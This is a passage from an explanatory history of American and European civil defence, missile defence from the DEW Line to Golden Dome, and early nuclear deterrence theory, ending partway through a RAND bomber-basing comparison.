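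In April 1946 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published a plan by Edward Teller and the economists Jacob Marschak and Lawrence Klein to disperse the large cities. Congress included guidelines for industrial dispersal in the Defense Production Act of 1950, and in August 1951 Truman announced a policy to encourage building new defence plants outside crowded areas.

The government did not force existing industry or residents to move. Franck and colleagues had foreseen this problem and thought dispersal would be easier for countries whose governments could order people and factories to move. Millions of Americans did leave the cities in the 1950s, but mostly because they wanted houses with gardens. Their new suburbs surrounded the old centres, which gave some protection against a Hiroshima-sized bomb but not against a hydrogen bomb.

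### The first American shelter programme

Truman at first regarded civil defence as a job for states and cities. The generals did not want it either, because they feared it would take money from their small budgets. The armed forces trained their doctors, but *Radiological Defense*, the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project's collection of lectures from 1947 to 1949, admits that nobody yet had a satisfactory way to handle the mass casualties of an atomic war.

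The Soviet bomb of 1949 and the Korean War changed Truman's mind. In December 1950, shortly after China entered the war, he created the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA). *American Civil Defense 1945* (Blanchard, 1985), a history by a planner at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), describes the FCDA's plan for a national shelter system. The agency planned to first find existing shelters in the cities most likely to be targets, then improve buildings that could serve as shelters, and finally build new ones where there were too few. It expected the whole civil defence programme to cost about $3 billion and asked Congress for $403 million to begin, including $250 million for shelters. Congress granted $31.75 million and rejected the shelter programme.

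The FCDA was partly to blame. Its officials could not tell Congress what the $250 million would buy or how many lives it would save, and one of them said the sum had seemed like a good first start. The director, Millard Caldwell, a former governor with no experience of civil defence, remarked that a comprehensive system would cost $300 billion. He was thinking of deep blast shelters for every American, which nobody was proposing. His figure was close to the country's annual output, and opponents used it for years to argue that smaller sums were pointless.

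Truman asked for more than $1.5 billion for civil defence over three years, and Congress appropriated about a tenth of it. By March 1951, when the Federal Civil Defense Administration made its request, the front in Korea was stabilising and the fear of a Soviet attack on Europe was fading. The law also described civil defence as mainly a state and local responsibility, and the committees that controlled the money took this to mean that the federal government should give advice and training.

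In 1952 a group of universities completed Project East River, a large study of civil defence for the government. It concluded that civil defence could cope only if the military kept the number of bombs low enough and gave enough warning. The project's *Civil Defense Aspects of Biological, Chemical, and Radiological Warfare* (1952) covered attacks on crops and animals as well as on people.

### Evacuation, and the fallout from Bravo

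President Eisenhower's civil defence director, Val Peterson, concluded from the first hydrogen bombs that cities would be doomed in a nuclear attack. His agency, the FCDA, dropped the shelter plan and told people to leave before the bombs arrived. This made some sense while an attack would have come from bombers that took hours to cross the Arctic.

The Castle Bravo test of March 1954 undermined the new policy almost at once. A bomb that explodes near the ground draws up large amounts of soil, which mixes with radioactive fragments of split nuclei and comes down with the wind as fallout. At Bravo it fell on inhabited islands and on the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Planners had thought of fallout as a minor hazard close to the explosion, but Blanchard writes that they now knew a lethal amount could cover thousands of square miles. People who had driven out of a city might be caught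 in the open under it.

Fallout is also much easier to shield against than blast, because it weakens quickly. As a rule of thumb, the radiation falls to a tenth each time the time since the explosion increases sevenfold. If the level is 1,000 after one hour, it is about 100 after seven hours, 10 after two days and 1 after two weeks. A person who spends those two weeks behind enough concrete or earth avoids most of the danger, and the shelter does not have to withstand a blast.

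The administration nevertheless stuck to evacuation through 1955. One plan was to dig trenches along the highways, where evacuees could take cover under tarpaper when the warning came. Congressman Chet Holifield, who held long hearings on civil defence and wanted a national shelter system, had a low opinion of the policy. Peterson had to defend it to him, and then explain to the committee that controlled funding why he was trying to do so much.

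### The Gaither Report and Kahn's study

The FCDA eventually changed its mind and proposed a shelter system costing $32 billion. In April 1957 Eisenhower appointed a committee to study the proposal, usually called the Gaither Committee after its first chairman. The committee soon widened its study to all of national security, and gave highest priority to protecting and strengthening American bombers and missiles. It also recommended spending $25 billion over several years on fallout shelters, which it said would "save nearly half the casualties" in a nuclear war. It could find no other defence likely to save more lives for the same money.

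That would have cost about $145 for every American. In Eisenhower's first term, Congress had spent roughly 40 cents a head each year on civil defence. Eisenhower turned the proposal down. He wanted a balanced budget and was trying to ease relations with the Soviet Union, and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, also opposed the shelters. In 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, his administration reorganised the civil defence agency and published a plan under which states and cities would create the shelters and the federal government would advise them.

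Herman Kahn led a study of shelters and evacuation at RAND, which published its report in 1958. He objected to treating all nuclear wars as equally hopeless. A war that killed 20 million Americans would be a catastrophe, but much better than one that killed 80 million, and he thought preparation could reduce the toll that much. He also believed the economy could recover from many possible wars. This was harder to show, because nobody knew how a society would behave after losing its largest cities. But saving 60 million people would be worth a great deal even if recovery took much longer than he hoped.

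### Kennedy's shelter drive

In May 1961 President Kennedy made a more modest case to Congress. He described shelters as insurance, because deterrence depends on people calculating rationally and a war might begin through accident, miscalculation or madness. He acknowledged that civil defence could not deter an attack or guarantee protection from blast.

Two months later, during a crisis over Berlin, Kennedy gave a speech that left it unclear what each citizen should do, and many people panicked about getting a shelter. The administration then shifted its focus from backyard shelters to public ones. It asked for $207.6 million to find and mark suitable spaces in existing buildings and stock them with food and water. Congress approved the whole sum, the first time since the war that it had fully funded a civil defence request.

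The survey had found 110 million shelter places by November 1963, more than twice as many as expected. About 70 million were immediately usable and had the owners' consent, but the government had stocked only 14 million, enough for about one American in thirteen. These were mostly in existing buildings. Kennedy had wanted to subsidise new shelters in schools, hospitals and welfare institutions, and to include shelters in federal buildings as an example, but Congress never funded either scheme.

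Blanchard records how large the difference usually was between what officials asked for and what they got:

| Year | Proposal | Asked for | Granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | First FCDA budget | $403 million | $31.75 million |
| 1957 | Gaither Committee's fallout shelters | $25 billion | Eisenhower declined to propose it |
| 1961 | Kennedy's survey and stocking | $207.6 million | $207.6 million |
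| Fiscal 1964 | Continuing the programme | $346.9 million | $87.8 million, after a House subcommittee's cut |
| Fiscal 1965 | President Johnson's first request | $358 million | $105.2 million |
| Fiscal 1969 | Johnson's last request | $77.3 million | $60.5 million |

Congress came closest to building shelters after the Cuban crisis of 1962. A House subcommittee at first doubted Kennedy's shelter subsidies and heard months of testimony against them, but it ended up supporting them, and the full House passed the bill in September 1963. But Albert Thomas, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled the money, announced, "We're not building any fallout shelters, period." In March 1964 Senator Henry Jackson put the bill aside after the White House failed to confirm that President Johnson wanted it.

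### Britain and Switzerland

Britain had a much harder problem because it had no empty interior to disperse into. Franck and his colleagues had warned that England's crowded cities and industries would put it in a desperate position. In a secret 1955 study, a British group led by the civil servant William Strath estimated that ten 10-megaton hydrogen bombs could kill about 12 million people. Britain had set up a volunteer Civil Defence Corps in 1949, but the government disbanded it in 1968 to save money. Successive governments also decided against a national system of public shelters.

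Switzerland went much further. A 1963 law required anyone building a new house to include a shelter, and later versions let some owners pay towards a public one instead. The country now has shelter places for practically its entire population. The Swiss had the advantage of being neutral, so they could expect much of their danger to come from explosions in other countries, and shelters protect well against the fallout. But they also had a better way to pay. The cost was a small part of the price of each new building and was spread over decades, so the programme did not depend on a legislature voting billions of dollars while it was still frightened. The American government could have done the same, at least for new buildings, although it would have had to make states or owners comply.

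### Whether shelters were worth having

Blanchard writes that every government study of civil defence from 1945 to 1974 found that it could save tens of millions of lives, and concludes that its main problems were social and political. He worked in civil defence, and the studies had to guess how many bombs would fall, how much warning people would get and whether they would reach the shelters. But the case for fallout shelters rests on simple physics. A shelter that cuts radiation to a fortieth reduces a fatal dose of 4,000 roentgens to 100, which almost everyone survives. People a hundred miles downwind of an explosion would need little more than such a shelter stocked with water and food.

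The case for blast shelters was much weaker. Deep shelters for everyone would have cost twelve times as much as the Gaither Committee's programme, if Caldwell's guess was roughly right. Once missiles could arrive half an hour after launch, many people in the cities would not have reached a shelter in time. Technical change therefore explains more of the failure than Blanchard allows. In about four years the FCDA went from planning city shelters to planning evacuation and then learned that evacuees could die of fallout, so congressmen were understandably reluctant to pay for its latest plan.

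Some opponents had poor reasons. Thomas liked to repeat what the mayor of Hamburg had told him after the war, that the best place to be during the bombing was outdoors. That may have been true in Hamburg, where fire was the main danger, but outdoors is the worst place to be in fallout. He also thought that corner drugstores stocked enough medical supplies, though people could not safely walk to them through fallout.

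Other critics said that civil defence gave people false confidence. According to the history magazine Origins, Kennedy's programme raised doubts about whether shelters would work or only frighten people by making nuclear war easier to imagine. The FCDA had earlier used a cartoon turtle named Bert to teach schoolchildren to "duck and cover", an example of the period's public education cited by CNA (2026), an American research organisation. Ducking can protect a child from flying glass several miles from an explosion, but not near the centre. A campaign that didn't explain this difference could easily mislead people, which is a reason to explain it. People far from the targets would still need shelters from fallout.

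A more serious worry was that shelters might make war more likely, because a protected country might be more willing to strike first and its enemy might attack early out of fear. When President Reagan requested $252 million for civil defence for fiscal 1983, critics called it part of a strategy for fighting a nuclear war and also said it would be useless. These objections are difficult to combine, because a programme that saves hardly anyone gives a government little reason to feel safe in attacking. Even the Gaither Committee's shelters would have prevented at most half the casualties, and it is hard to believe that an American president would have accepted the rest. An enemy could still have misread the purpose of cheap fallout shelters, but they were probably not a large threat to deterrence.

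Evacuation during a crisis was more dangerous, because emptying the cities could look like the last step before an attack. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger revived the idea in 1975, partly so that the United States could respond if the Soviet Union evacuated its cities to intimidate the Americans. Each government might then have emptied its cities because the other had. A group including Kahn, Teller and Eugene Wigner had warned Johnson in 1966 against relying on last-minute preparations. They thought a government might find even simple measures against fallout too provocative or alarming to order in a fast-moving crisis. Their argument favours building shelters in calm periods, when Congress was least willing to pay for them.

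### Shelter policy since the 1970s

The American shelter system declined gradually. In 1972 the government stopped routinely marking and stocking shelters and put this work off until a crisis. Local officials increasingly used civil defence money to prepare for floods and storms, and in 1979 the programme became part of the new FEMA. Congress gave Reagan $147.8 million of the $252 million he requested, and doubted that his plan to evacuate people in a crisis would work.

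Roberts (2014) notes in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era* that civil defence drills and agencies also helped communities respond to fires, floods and hurricanes, although scholars generally concentrate on how poorly civil defence protected the country against attack. The agencies therefore survived after people had largely stopped planning for the war they were meant for. According to CNA, emergency managers focused on terrorism after the Cold War, then on large hurricanes and pandemics.

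Interest in civil defence has recently returned. CNA (2025) writes that federal, state and local agencies had stopped using the term, but that the United States again faces a risk of foreign intervention at home. Switzerland still maintains its shelters. The United States has no comparable national system, and federal advice for a nuclear explosion is to get inside the nearest solid building and stay there. This relies on the same protection from fallout as Kennedy's shelters, but people would have to find the building themselves, and it might not have food or water.

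## Shielding by interception: air and missile defence

The United States has spent far more on active defence, the attempt to shoot down bombers and missiles, than on shelters. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) puts the cost of missile defence alone at about $400 billion over more than 65 years. It finds that no system has yet been shown to work against a realistic attack by intercontinental missiles.

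### Why atomic weapons changed the standard

Before 1945 an air defence could miss most of the attackers and still succeed. Suppose it shoots down 10 per cent of the bombers in each raid and the attacker can't replace them. After ten raids, 35 per cent of the force is left (0.9¹⁰). Even if the attacker never stops, all its raids together deliver only as many bombs as nine raids at full strength (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9). Such losses ruin a conventional campaign, which has to hit the same cities repeatedly. With atomic bombs, the 90 per cent of bombers that get through on the first night may do enough damage that the attacker doesn't need another raid.

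Brodie (1946) wrote in *Implications for Military Policy* that conventional bombing decided wars through its cumulative effect, which gave the defender time to win control of the air, but the atomic bomb took that time away.

In 1944 Britain had to defend London against the V-1, a pilotless German flying bomb. On the night of 15 June the Germans launched 244 at the city, and the defenders brought down only 33, according to the RAF officer John Alexander. The British then reorganised their guns and fighters. By Brodie's count, on 28 August they shot down 97 of the 101 V-1s that approached England, and the other four reached London. Time's *The Score for Robots* gives the totals for 80 days: the Germans launched 8,000 V-1s, and about 2,300 reached British targets, killing 5,817 people. London could absorb that, but Brodie wrote that if the four that got through on 28 August had been atomic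 bombs, the survivors would not have thought the record good. The Hiroshima bomb killed about twelve times as many people at once as the V-1s killed in those 80 days.

Senior officers were more hopeful. Admiral Chester Nimitz said in October 1945 that people had found a counter to every weapon that had yet appeared. Brodie disputed the history, but his better point was that earlier counters had only reduced the damage to a level that a ship or city could survive, while a defence against atomic bombs had to stop practically all of them.

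### The leakage sum

Let *p* be the chance of stopping any one warhead and *n* the number of warheads. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, *n*(1 − *p*) warheads get through on average, and the chance that none gets through is *pⁿ*. Against 100 warheads, a defence with a 95 per cent chance of stopping each one lets through five on average and has a 0.6 per cent chance of stopping them all.

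| Warheads | Average number through at *p* = 0.95 | Chance that none gets through at *p* = 0.95 | *p* needed for an even chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.933 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 50 | practically zero | 0.9993 |

Independence means that one interceptor's failure does not make another's more likely. Real interceptors share radars, software and designs, so they tend to fail together. In an extreme case, a defence might stop every warhead 95 per cent of the time and none the other 5 per cent. On average, five warheads in 100 would still get through. Shared failures can therefore make a perfect result more likely, but they also make a complete collapse a serious possibility.

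Failures with a shared cause do more harm when a defender relies on firing several times at each warhead. Two interceptors that each hit 78 per cent of the time will both miss only about 5 per cent of the time if their failures are independent. If they always fail together, for example because both home on the same decoy, the second adds nothing and 22 warheads in 100 get through.

Decoys can defeat a defence even if its interceptors rarely miss. Suppose an attacker launches 100 warheads, each with nine decoys that look the same on radar, and the defender has 200 interceptors that hit 95 per cent of their targets. If the defender fires each interceptor at a different one of the 1,000 objects, about 20 of the 200 targets will be warheads. The interceptors will destroy about 19 of those, and about 81 warheads will get through.

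A defence that stops only some warheads could still save many lives. Anyone who accepted Kahn's argument for shelters should also want a defence that stops half the warheads if no better one is available. But an attacker who expects to lose half its warheads can build twice as many. Whether the defence is worth having then depends largely on which side can add to its forces more cheaply.

### Radars and computers against bombers

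The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, made American air defence urgent. In 1951 Project Charles, a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), concluded that no single invention would solve the problem, but that digital computers could combine reports from many radars much faster than people could. MIT set up the Lincoln Laboratory that year to develop the idea. In 1952 the laboratory's Summer Study, whose members included Oppenheimer, recommended a chain of radars across the far north to give three to six hours' warning of bombers crossing the Arctic.

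Many Air Force officers disliked this advice because they feared that air defence would take money from their bombers. Some also suspected the scientists of wanting to weaken America's ability to retaliate. This suspicion came up again in 1954, at the hearing that ended Oppenheimer's security clearance.

Truman approved the radar chain, the Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, in his last weeks as president. It went into operation in the summer of 1957, with nearly 60 stations along some 3,000 miles of Arctic coast, and cost roughly half a billion dollars. The computer network, SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), had more than 20 centres that tracked aircraft by radar and worked out where fighters and anti-aircraft missiles should intercept them. The Air Force opened the first centre in 1958 and completed the network in the early 1960s. Estimates of its cost run from $8 billion to $12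 billion, several times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

The first Soviet intercontinental missile flew within weeks of the DEW Line's opening. Radars built to watch for aircraft could not give useful warning of a missile, and no fighter could catch one. Missiles also made SAGE less reliable against bombers, because they could destroy its above-ground centres before the bombers arrived.

The bomber defences still had some use, because for several years after 1957 the Soviet Union had few long-range missiles and relied mainly on bombers to reach the United States. But the system, designed in the early 1950s, reached full strength about a decade later, when bombers were already becoming a less important threat. The Air Force began closing SAGE centres in the 1960s and shut down the last ones in the 1980s.

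### From Nike-Zeus to Sentinel

The Army had started thinking about missiles earlier. In March 1955 it asked Bell Laboratories, the telephone company's research arm, for an 18-month study of how to defend the country in the 1960s. According to *History of ABM Development*, Bell's engineers at first expected to concentrate on very fast aircraft and similar targets, while keeping ballistic missiles in mind. Their work led to Nike-Zeus, a rocket that would destroy an incoming nuclear warhead with one of its own.

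Zeus could do this under test conditions. In July 1962 a Zeus interceptor flew close enough to a dummy warhead over the Pacific to have destroyed it with a nuclear explosion. But the system could track only one target and one interceptor at a time because, according to *NIKE-X System*, it was meant to defend against a fairly light attack. By about 1960 the planners had to assume that by the early 1970s the Soviet Union could send many missiles together, along with decoys, radar jamming and chaff (clouds of thin metal strips that reflect radar). Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, refused to deploy Zeus, and in 1963 the Army turned to a successor called Nike-X.

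Nike-X's radars steered their beams electronically instead of turning a dish, so they could follow many objects at once. The system came to include two kinds of interceptor. The long-range Spartan would explode above the atmosphere and could defend a large area. The much faster Sprint would launch only after the incoming objects had re-entered the atmosphere, where light decoys slow down and fall behind the warheads. Waiting made the warheads easier to identify, but it left only seconds to hit them, and each Sprint site could protect only a small area.

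In September 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a light defence built from these parts at an estimated cost of about $5 billion. According to Time's *The ABM* (anti-ballistic missile), it was meant to stop a Chinese attack of 20 to 30 missiles in the 1970s, although China had no intercontinental missiles in service yet. Sentinel might also stop a missile launched by accident and give American missile silos some protection. Many supporters saw it as the first step towards a full defence against the Soviet Union.

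### The dispute of 1967–69

McNamara spent most of the speech arguing against missile defence. He said that a heavy shield against the Soviet Union, costing some $40 billion, would fail because the Soviets would add enough missiles to get through it. Both countries would spend a great deal and be no safer. He accepted the light version, Sentinel, only on "marginal grounds". Time reports that opponents quoted the speech from then on. People joked that Sentinel was a defence against Republicans, and according to Time, Lyndon Johnson decided to build it at least as much for domestic reasons as for foreign ones.

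The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe set out the technical case against Sentinel in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Bethe had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, and Garwin had designed the first hydrogen bomb test. They pointed out that nothing slows a light object in space, so a metal-coated balloon travels alongside a warhead for most of the flight. If the attacker puts the warhead inside a similar balloon, radar detects only balloons. Chaff can also hide warheads, and a nuclear explosion at high altitude can blind radars for minutes. An attacker can prepare these measures after seeing how the defence works. Bethe thought the Chinese would do so and told *Time* that their missile deployment "will probably be determined by our ABM system".

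The economic side of this argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount the defender must spend to offset each dollar of added offence. Suppose another warhead costs the attacker $10 million, and the defender needs two more interceptors at $8 million each to stop it. The ratio is 1.6 to 1, and a defender with the same budget as the attacker will gradually lose. If ten convincing decoys cost the attacker only $1 million, and the defender has to fire two interceptors at each, the ratio rises to 160 to 1.

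Supporters replied that a bad cost ratio need not rule out defence when the defender is much richer, as the United States was compared with China. A defender may also reasonably pay more to save a city than an attacker pays to threaten it. The strategist Donald Brennan objected to the critics' priorities and thought that a government should prefer live Americans to dead Russians. These are good arguments for a modest defence against a poor enemy, but they are much weaker for a defence against the Soviet Union, which could afford to keep adding warheads.

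Albert Wohlstetter, the RAND strategist, later challenged McNamara's picture of an arms race in which two governments keep overreacting to each other. He showed that American forecasts in the 1960s had usually underestimated how many missiles the Soviets would deploy, and that American spending on long-range nuclear forces had fallen since the 1950s. Both findings are hard to reconcile with McNamara's picture. But McNamara had a good example in missile defence. The Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and the United States put several warheads on each missile partly to overwhelm them.

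Ordinary voters didn't need to know about the cost-exchange ratio to object to Sentinel. Its interceptors carried nuclear warheads, and the Army wanted to put them near cities. *Stopping Sentinel*, a history of the campaign against the system, describes how a researcher named Mack at the University of Washington found the proposed sites by writing to local newspapers and officials. By early summer 1968 he reported that at least seven of the first ten locations were very close to population centres. A congressman from Seattle put his report into the official record, and protests followed in several cities.

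### Safeguard

On 14 March 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which used much the same equipment but mainly protected missile silos in thinly populated areas, with twelve sites planned. Silos were much easier to defend than cities because the defence could still serve its purpose if some warheads got through, which would be a disaster in a city. If it saved only 200 of 1,000 silos, the United States could still retaliate, so the attacker would have less reason to strike.

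Bethe accepted part of this argument. Time reports that he called the components "well designed" and agreed with using Sprint to protect silos, though he criticised Spartan's role. The Federation of American Scientists (1969), the atomic scientists' organisation, announced within a week that it would oppose Nixon's version too. Other critics said that equipment designed for Sentinel did not suit the new task. Each site relied on a few large radars that were easier to destroy than the silos. An attacker could aim at the radars first and leave the interceptors useless, which is the common failure that the leakage sum leaves out.

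The two sides also disagreed over whether the silos needed defending. The MIT scientist George Rathjens calculated that about a quarter of the missiles would survive the Soviet attack the Pentagon feared. Wohlstetter put the figure at about 5 per cent and accused Rathjens of mistakes about the strength of the silos and the power of Soviet warheads. In 1971 a committee of the Operations Research Society of America sided largely with Wohlstetter on the calculations. That strengthened the case for protecting the missiles, but it did not show that Safeguard could protect them, or that doing so was better than relying on submarines.

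The Senate came within one vote of stopping Safeguard in August 1969. Three years later the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited both countries to a few interceptors. The Army finished only one site, near Grand Forks, North Dakota, by which time the programme had cost about $6 billion. It declared the site fully operational on 28 September 1975. Within days the House of Representatives voted to close it, and the Army began shutting it down early the next year.

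The critics had the stronger argument about defending cities, since nobody showed how to tell warheads from good decoys in space. Wohlstetter was right that silos did not need a perfect defence, but Safeguard was a poor way to defend them.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied space-based interceptors and beam weapons such as lasers. Its supporters hoped to hit missiles in the boost phase, while their engines are still burning. A missile in this phase is bright and easy to find, and it still carries all its warheads and decoys, so one hit destroys them all.

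But the boost phase lasts only three to five minutes. On a flight from North Korea to the United States, the warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes and re-enter the atmosphere less than a minute before impact. To hit a missile in those first few minutes, a weapon must already be close to the launch site. Satellites in low orbit can't stay over one place, so at any moment most of them are too far away to help. The attacker can make interception harder by building missiles that burn faster, or by launching many from one area at once.

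In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984) thought SDI would probably never protect the whole country, and expected it to cause a large expansion of the arms race. In 1985, Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze set a test similar to McNamara's argument: a defence should be able to survive attack, and expanding it should cost less than adding the missiles needed to beat it.

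In 1987 the American Physical Society published a study of beam weapons by physicists with access to secret research. The leading lasers needed at least a hundred times more power, or still larger improvements, before they could be useful against missiles. The physicists expected that it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn whether such weapons were feasible. The shield Reagan had described was therefore far beyond the technology of the 1980s, though the study did not prove beam weapons impossible, and supporters could fairly reply that SDI was meant as research. The government spent about $30 billion on SDI and never deployed it. By 1991 the first President Bush had reduced the goal to stopping a limited attack.

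### The interceptors in service today

The United States now has one system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, for defending its mainland against intercontinental missiles. Its 44 interceptors, based in Alaska and California, are designed to destroy a warhead in space by colliding with it. Because they carry no explosives, they must hit the warhead itself, so decoys are at least as much of a problem as they were for Spartan.

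These interceptors have hit their targets in somewhat more than half of their tests. If four interceptors each have a 56 per cent chance of hitting and fail independently, the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.44⁴, or about 96 per cent. In 2017 President Trump gave a similar figure, 97 per cent, for the chance of stopping an incoming missile. An estimate this high is reasonable if the interceptors fail independently, but much too optimistic if all four share a fault or home in on the same decoy.

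The American Physical Society assessed the system against a limited threat of one North Korean missile, or ten fired in quick succession, and left out the larger Russian and Chinese forces. It concluded that American capabilities are low and will probably stay low for 15 years. It also noted that a missile defence gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but can encourage rivals to build more weapons before it reaches that point. The study did not judge whether a partial defence might help deter an attack or limit the damage, so it doesn't show that all spending on interceptors is wasted.

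Supporters point to recent wars. Heath Collins (2026), director of the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the agency's systems had saved thousands of lives in combat over the past year. These successes are real, but most were against shorter-range missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that Israel's Iron Dome, which is said to stop 80 to 90 per cent of short-range rockets, is no evidence that a defence of the United States would work. Those rockets are slower and carry conventional explosives, so a city can survive the ones that get through, as London did in 1944.

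### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered a much larger defence, soon named Golden Dome, to protect the country against attacks from Russia and China as well as smaller powers. The order called for interceptors in space that could hit missiles in the boost phase. Trump first said the system would cost $175 billion. The official estimate has since risen to $185 billion, and MeriTalk's *Sen King* (2026) reports that expected completion has been delayed seven years, to 2035.

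The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) gives a much higher estimate of about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that meets the order's objectives, with 60 per cent of it going to the interceptors in space. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the details. The United States would need 7,800 interceptors in orbit to have 20 within reach of ten missiles launched together, enough for two shots at each. Interceptors would cost $22 million each and last about five years, so the country would have to build roughly 30,000 over the 20 years. Cheaper rockets would not change the total much, because launches account for less than 5 per cent of the cost.

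The space layer would cost $743 billion and could engage ten missiles at once, or about $74 billion per missile. If the constellation had to grow in proportion to the attack, an enemy that added one missile at the same site for $1 billion, a very high estimate, would force the defender to spend about 74 times as much. The ratio would improve if the interceptors could also stop other kinds of attack, but they probably still wouldn't meet Nitze's test. CBO also expects that Russia or China could already overwhelm the whole system with a large attack.

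Wilkins (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, cites a still higher estimate of $3.6 trillion over 20 years from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, call space interceptors expensive and brittle, and think Russia and China could easily get around them.

The Pentagon objects that CBO estimated the cost of a system nobody is building. CBO's David Mosher agrees that he did not estimate the cost of the Pentagon's design, but says in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief* (2026) that the Pentagon's Golden Dome office repeatedly refused to brief his staff. The two figures don't contradict each other because they are for different systems. A $185 billion system could be worth building, but it would almost certainly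 do much less than Trump ordered, and the public can't tell how much less while the design is secret.

The current plan starts smaller. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that the first phase, due by 2028, would mostly use existing equipment. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, that phase is meant to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike aimed at killing American leaders. Technology that isn't ready, such as beam weapons, would come in a second phase by 2035. The first phase's aim is closer to Sentinel's than to Reagan's, and far fewer warheads should leak through in a small attack, though decoys would still be a problem.

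Work on the space interceptors also continues, and the Space Force has awarded 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion. In November 2026 it dropped several of them from parts of the competition because they had not done well enough at the first milestone, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Singapore broadcaster CNA in *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*.

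## Deterrence and the strategists who worked it out

An interceptor that often misses can still help prevent a war if it makes an attacker doubt that the attack will work. This is deterrence by denial, in which the defender threatens to keep the attacker from getting what it wants. In deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to hurt the attacker badly afterwards, even if it cannot stop the attack. The political scientist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in the late 1950s, and Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* uses it to examine NATO's plans.

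*Deterrence theory*, a reference article, states the condition for success as an inequality. Let *q* be the chance that the defender carries out its threat, *C* the cost to the attacker if it does, *p* the chance that the attack achieves its aim, and *B* the benefit of achieving it. The threat should work when

*qC* > *pB*.

Denial lowers *p*, while punishment raises *C*, and nuclear weapons raise *C* so far that even a small *q* can deter an attack. If an attacker values its cities a thousand times as much as what it hopes to gain, a 1 per cent chance of losing them in retaliation outweighs even a certain victory.

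But the attacker has some control over *q*. If it can destroy the defender's bombers on the ground, the defender can't retaliate however much it wants to. American writers saw this in principle within a year of Hiroshima, but took much longer to work out what it required.

### Viner, Brodie and the fear of retaliation

Frisch and Peierls had suggested a counter-threat in 1940. The economist Jacob Viner argued for the idea more fully in November 1945, in a paper reprinted as *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations* (Viner, 2024). The paper disputes the view, held by nearly everyone at the time, that the country that struck first would have the advantage. Viner reasoned that no country would keep all its atomic bombs together, so a country that had lost its cities could still destroy the attacker's, and it would hardly matter whose were destroyed a few hours earlier.

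Brodie, then at Yale, used a similar argument in 1946 to answer Oppenheimer, who had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors that relied by its nature on surprise and terror. Brodie wrote that this was true only if the aggressor had no need to fear retaliation. An aggressor that did fear it would know that even if it won, it would suffer far more destruction than Germany just had in defeat. A good chance of retaliation, or even the belief that there was one, was enough to deter an attack. Until then the main purpose of America's military establishment had been to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

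Brodie did not think bombs would keep the peace just by existing. An aggressor would have little to fear if it alone had bombs, or if it had secretly broken an international ban that everyone else obeyed. It might also hope to paralyse the United States by destroying Washington, where all the president's successors worked. Brodie's first recommendation was to guarantee that the country could retaliate after an attack, but he said little about how its airfields would survive one. He also thought it would make relatively little difference if one side had more bombs than the other.

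Later readers disagree about how well this has lasted. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) concedes that Brodie got some predictions wrong but finds nobody more prescient about the nuclear future. A critic at the Hoover Institution objects that Brodie and his co-authors drew permanent rules from the bombing of two flimsy cities that had taken no precautions, when a 20-kiloton bomb might do little damage to a hardened target. The critic is right about hardened targets, but this supports Brodie's case more than it weakens it. Missiles in concrete silos are much easier to protect than cities, so hardening does more to preserve the threat of retaliation than to protect people.

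### The study of bomber bases

In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the headquarters of the US Air Force, sent RAND questions about its bombers. According to RAND, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the chief of staff, had it speed up the work in 1952, and its analysts briefed the Air Force widely on the results. The full report was *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954).

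Under the existing plan for 1956, the Air Force would keep most of about 1,600 medium bombers on 30 bases in the United States and move them to about 70 bases overseas when war began. The overseas bases saved money because they were closer to the targets. A B-47 could attack targets 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling. With aerial tankers it could reach targets 3,600 miles away at about three times the cost, or 5,200 miles away at about ten times.

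But Soviet bombers could reach the overseas bases just as easily, and five-sixths of those bases lay within 100 miles of the sea, which made warning harder to get. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a single raid using 120 atomic bombs could also destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers at bases in the United States. With enough warning for the bombers to leave, losses would fall below 20 per cent.

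They compared four arrangements by what each would cost to destroy the same set of Soviet industrial targets:

- **Forward bases overseas.** These looked tolerable if the Soviets spent 30 bombs on them, but very expensive if they spent 120.
- **Overseas bases further back.** These did worst of all, because they needed more tankers and were still within reach of an atomic attack.
- **American bases with refuelling only in the air.** The bombers were safer, but in one comparison the campaign cost 3.2 times as much as it did when they could land to refuel.
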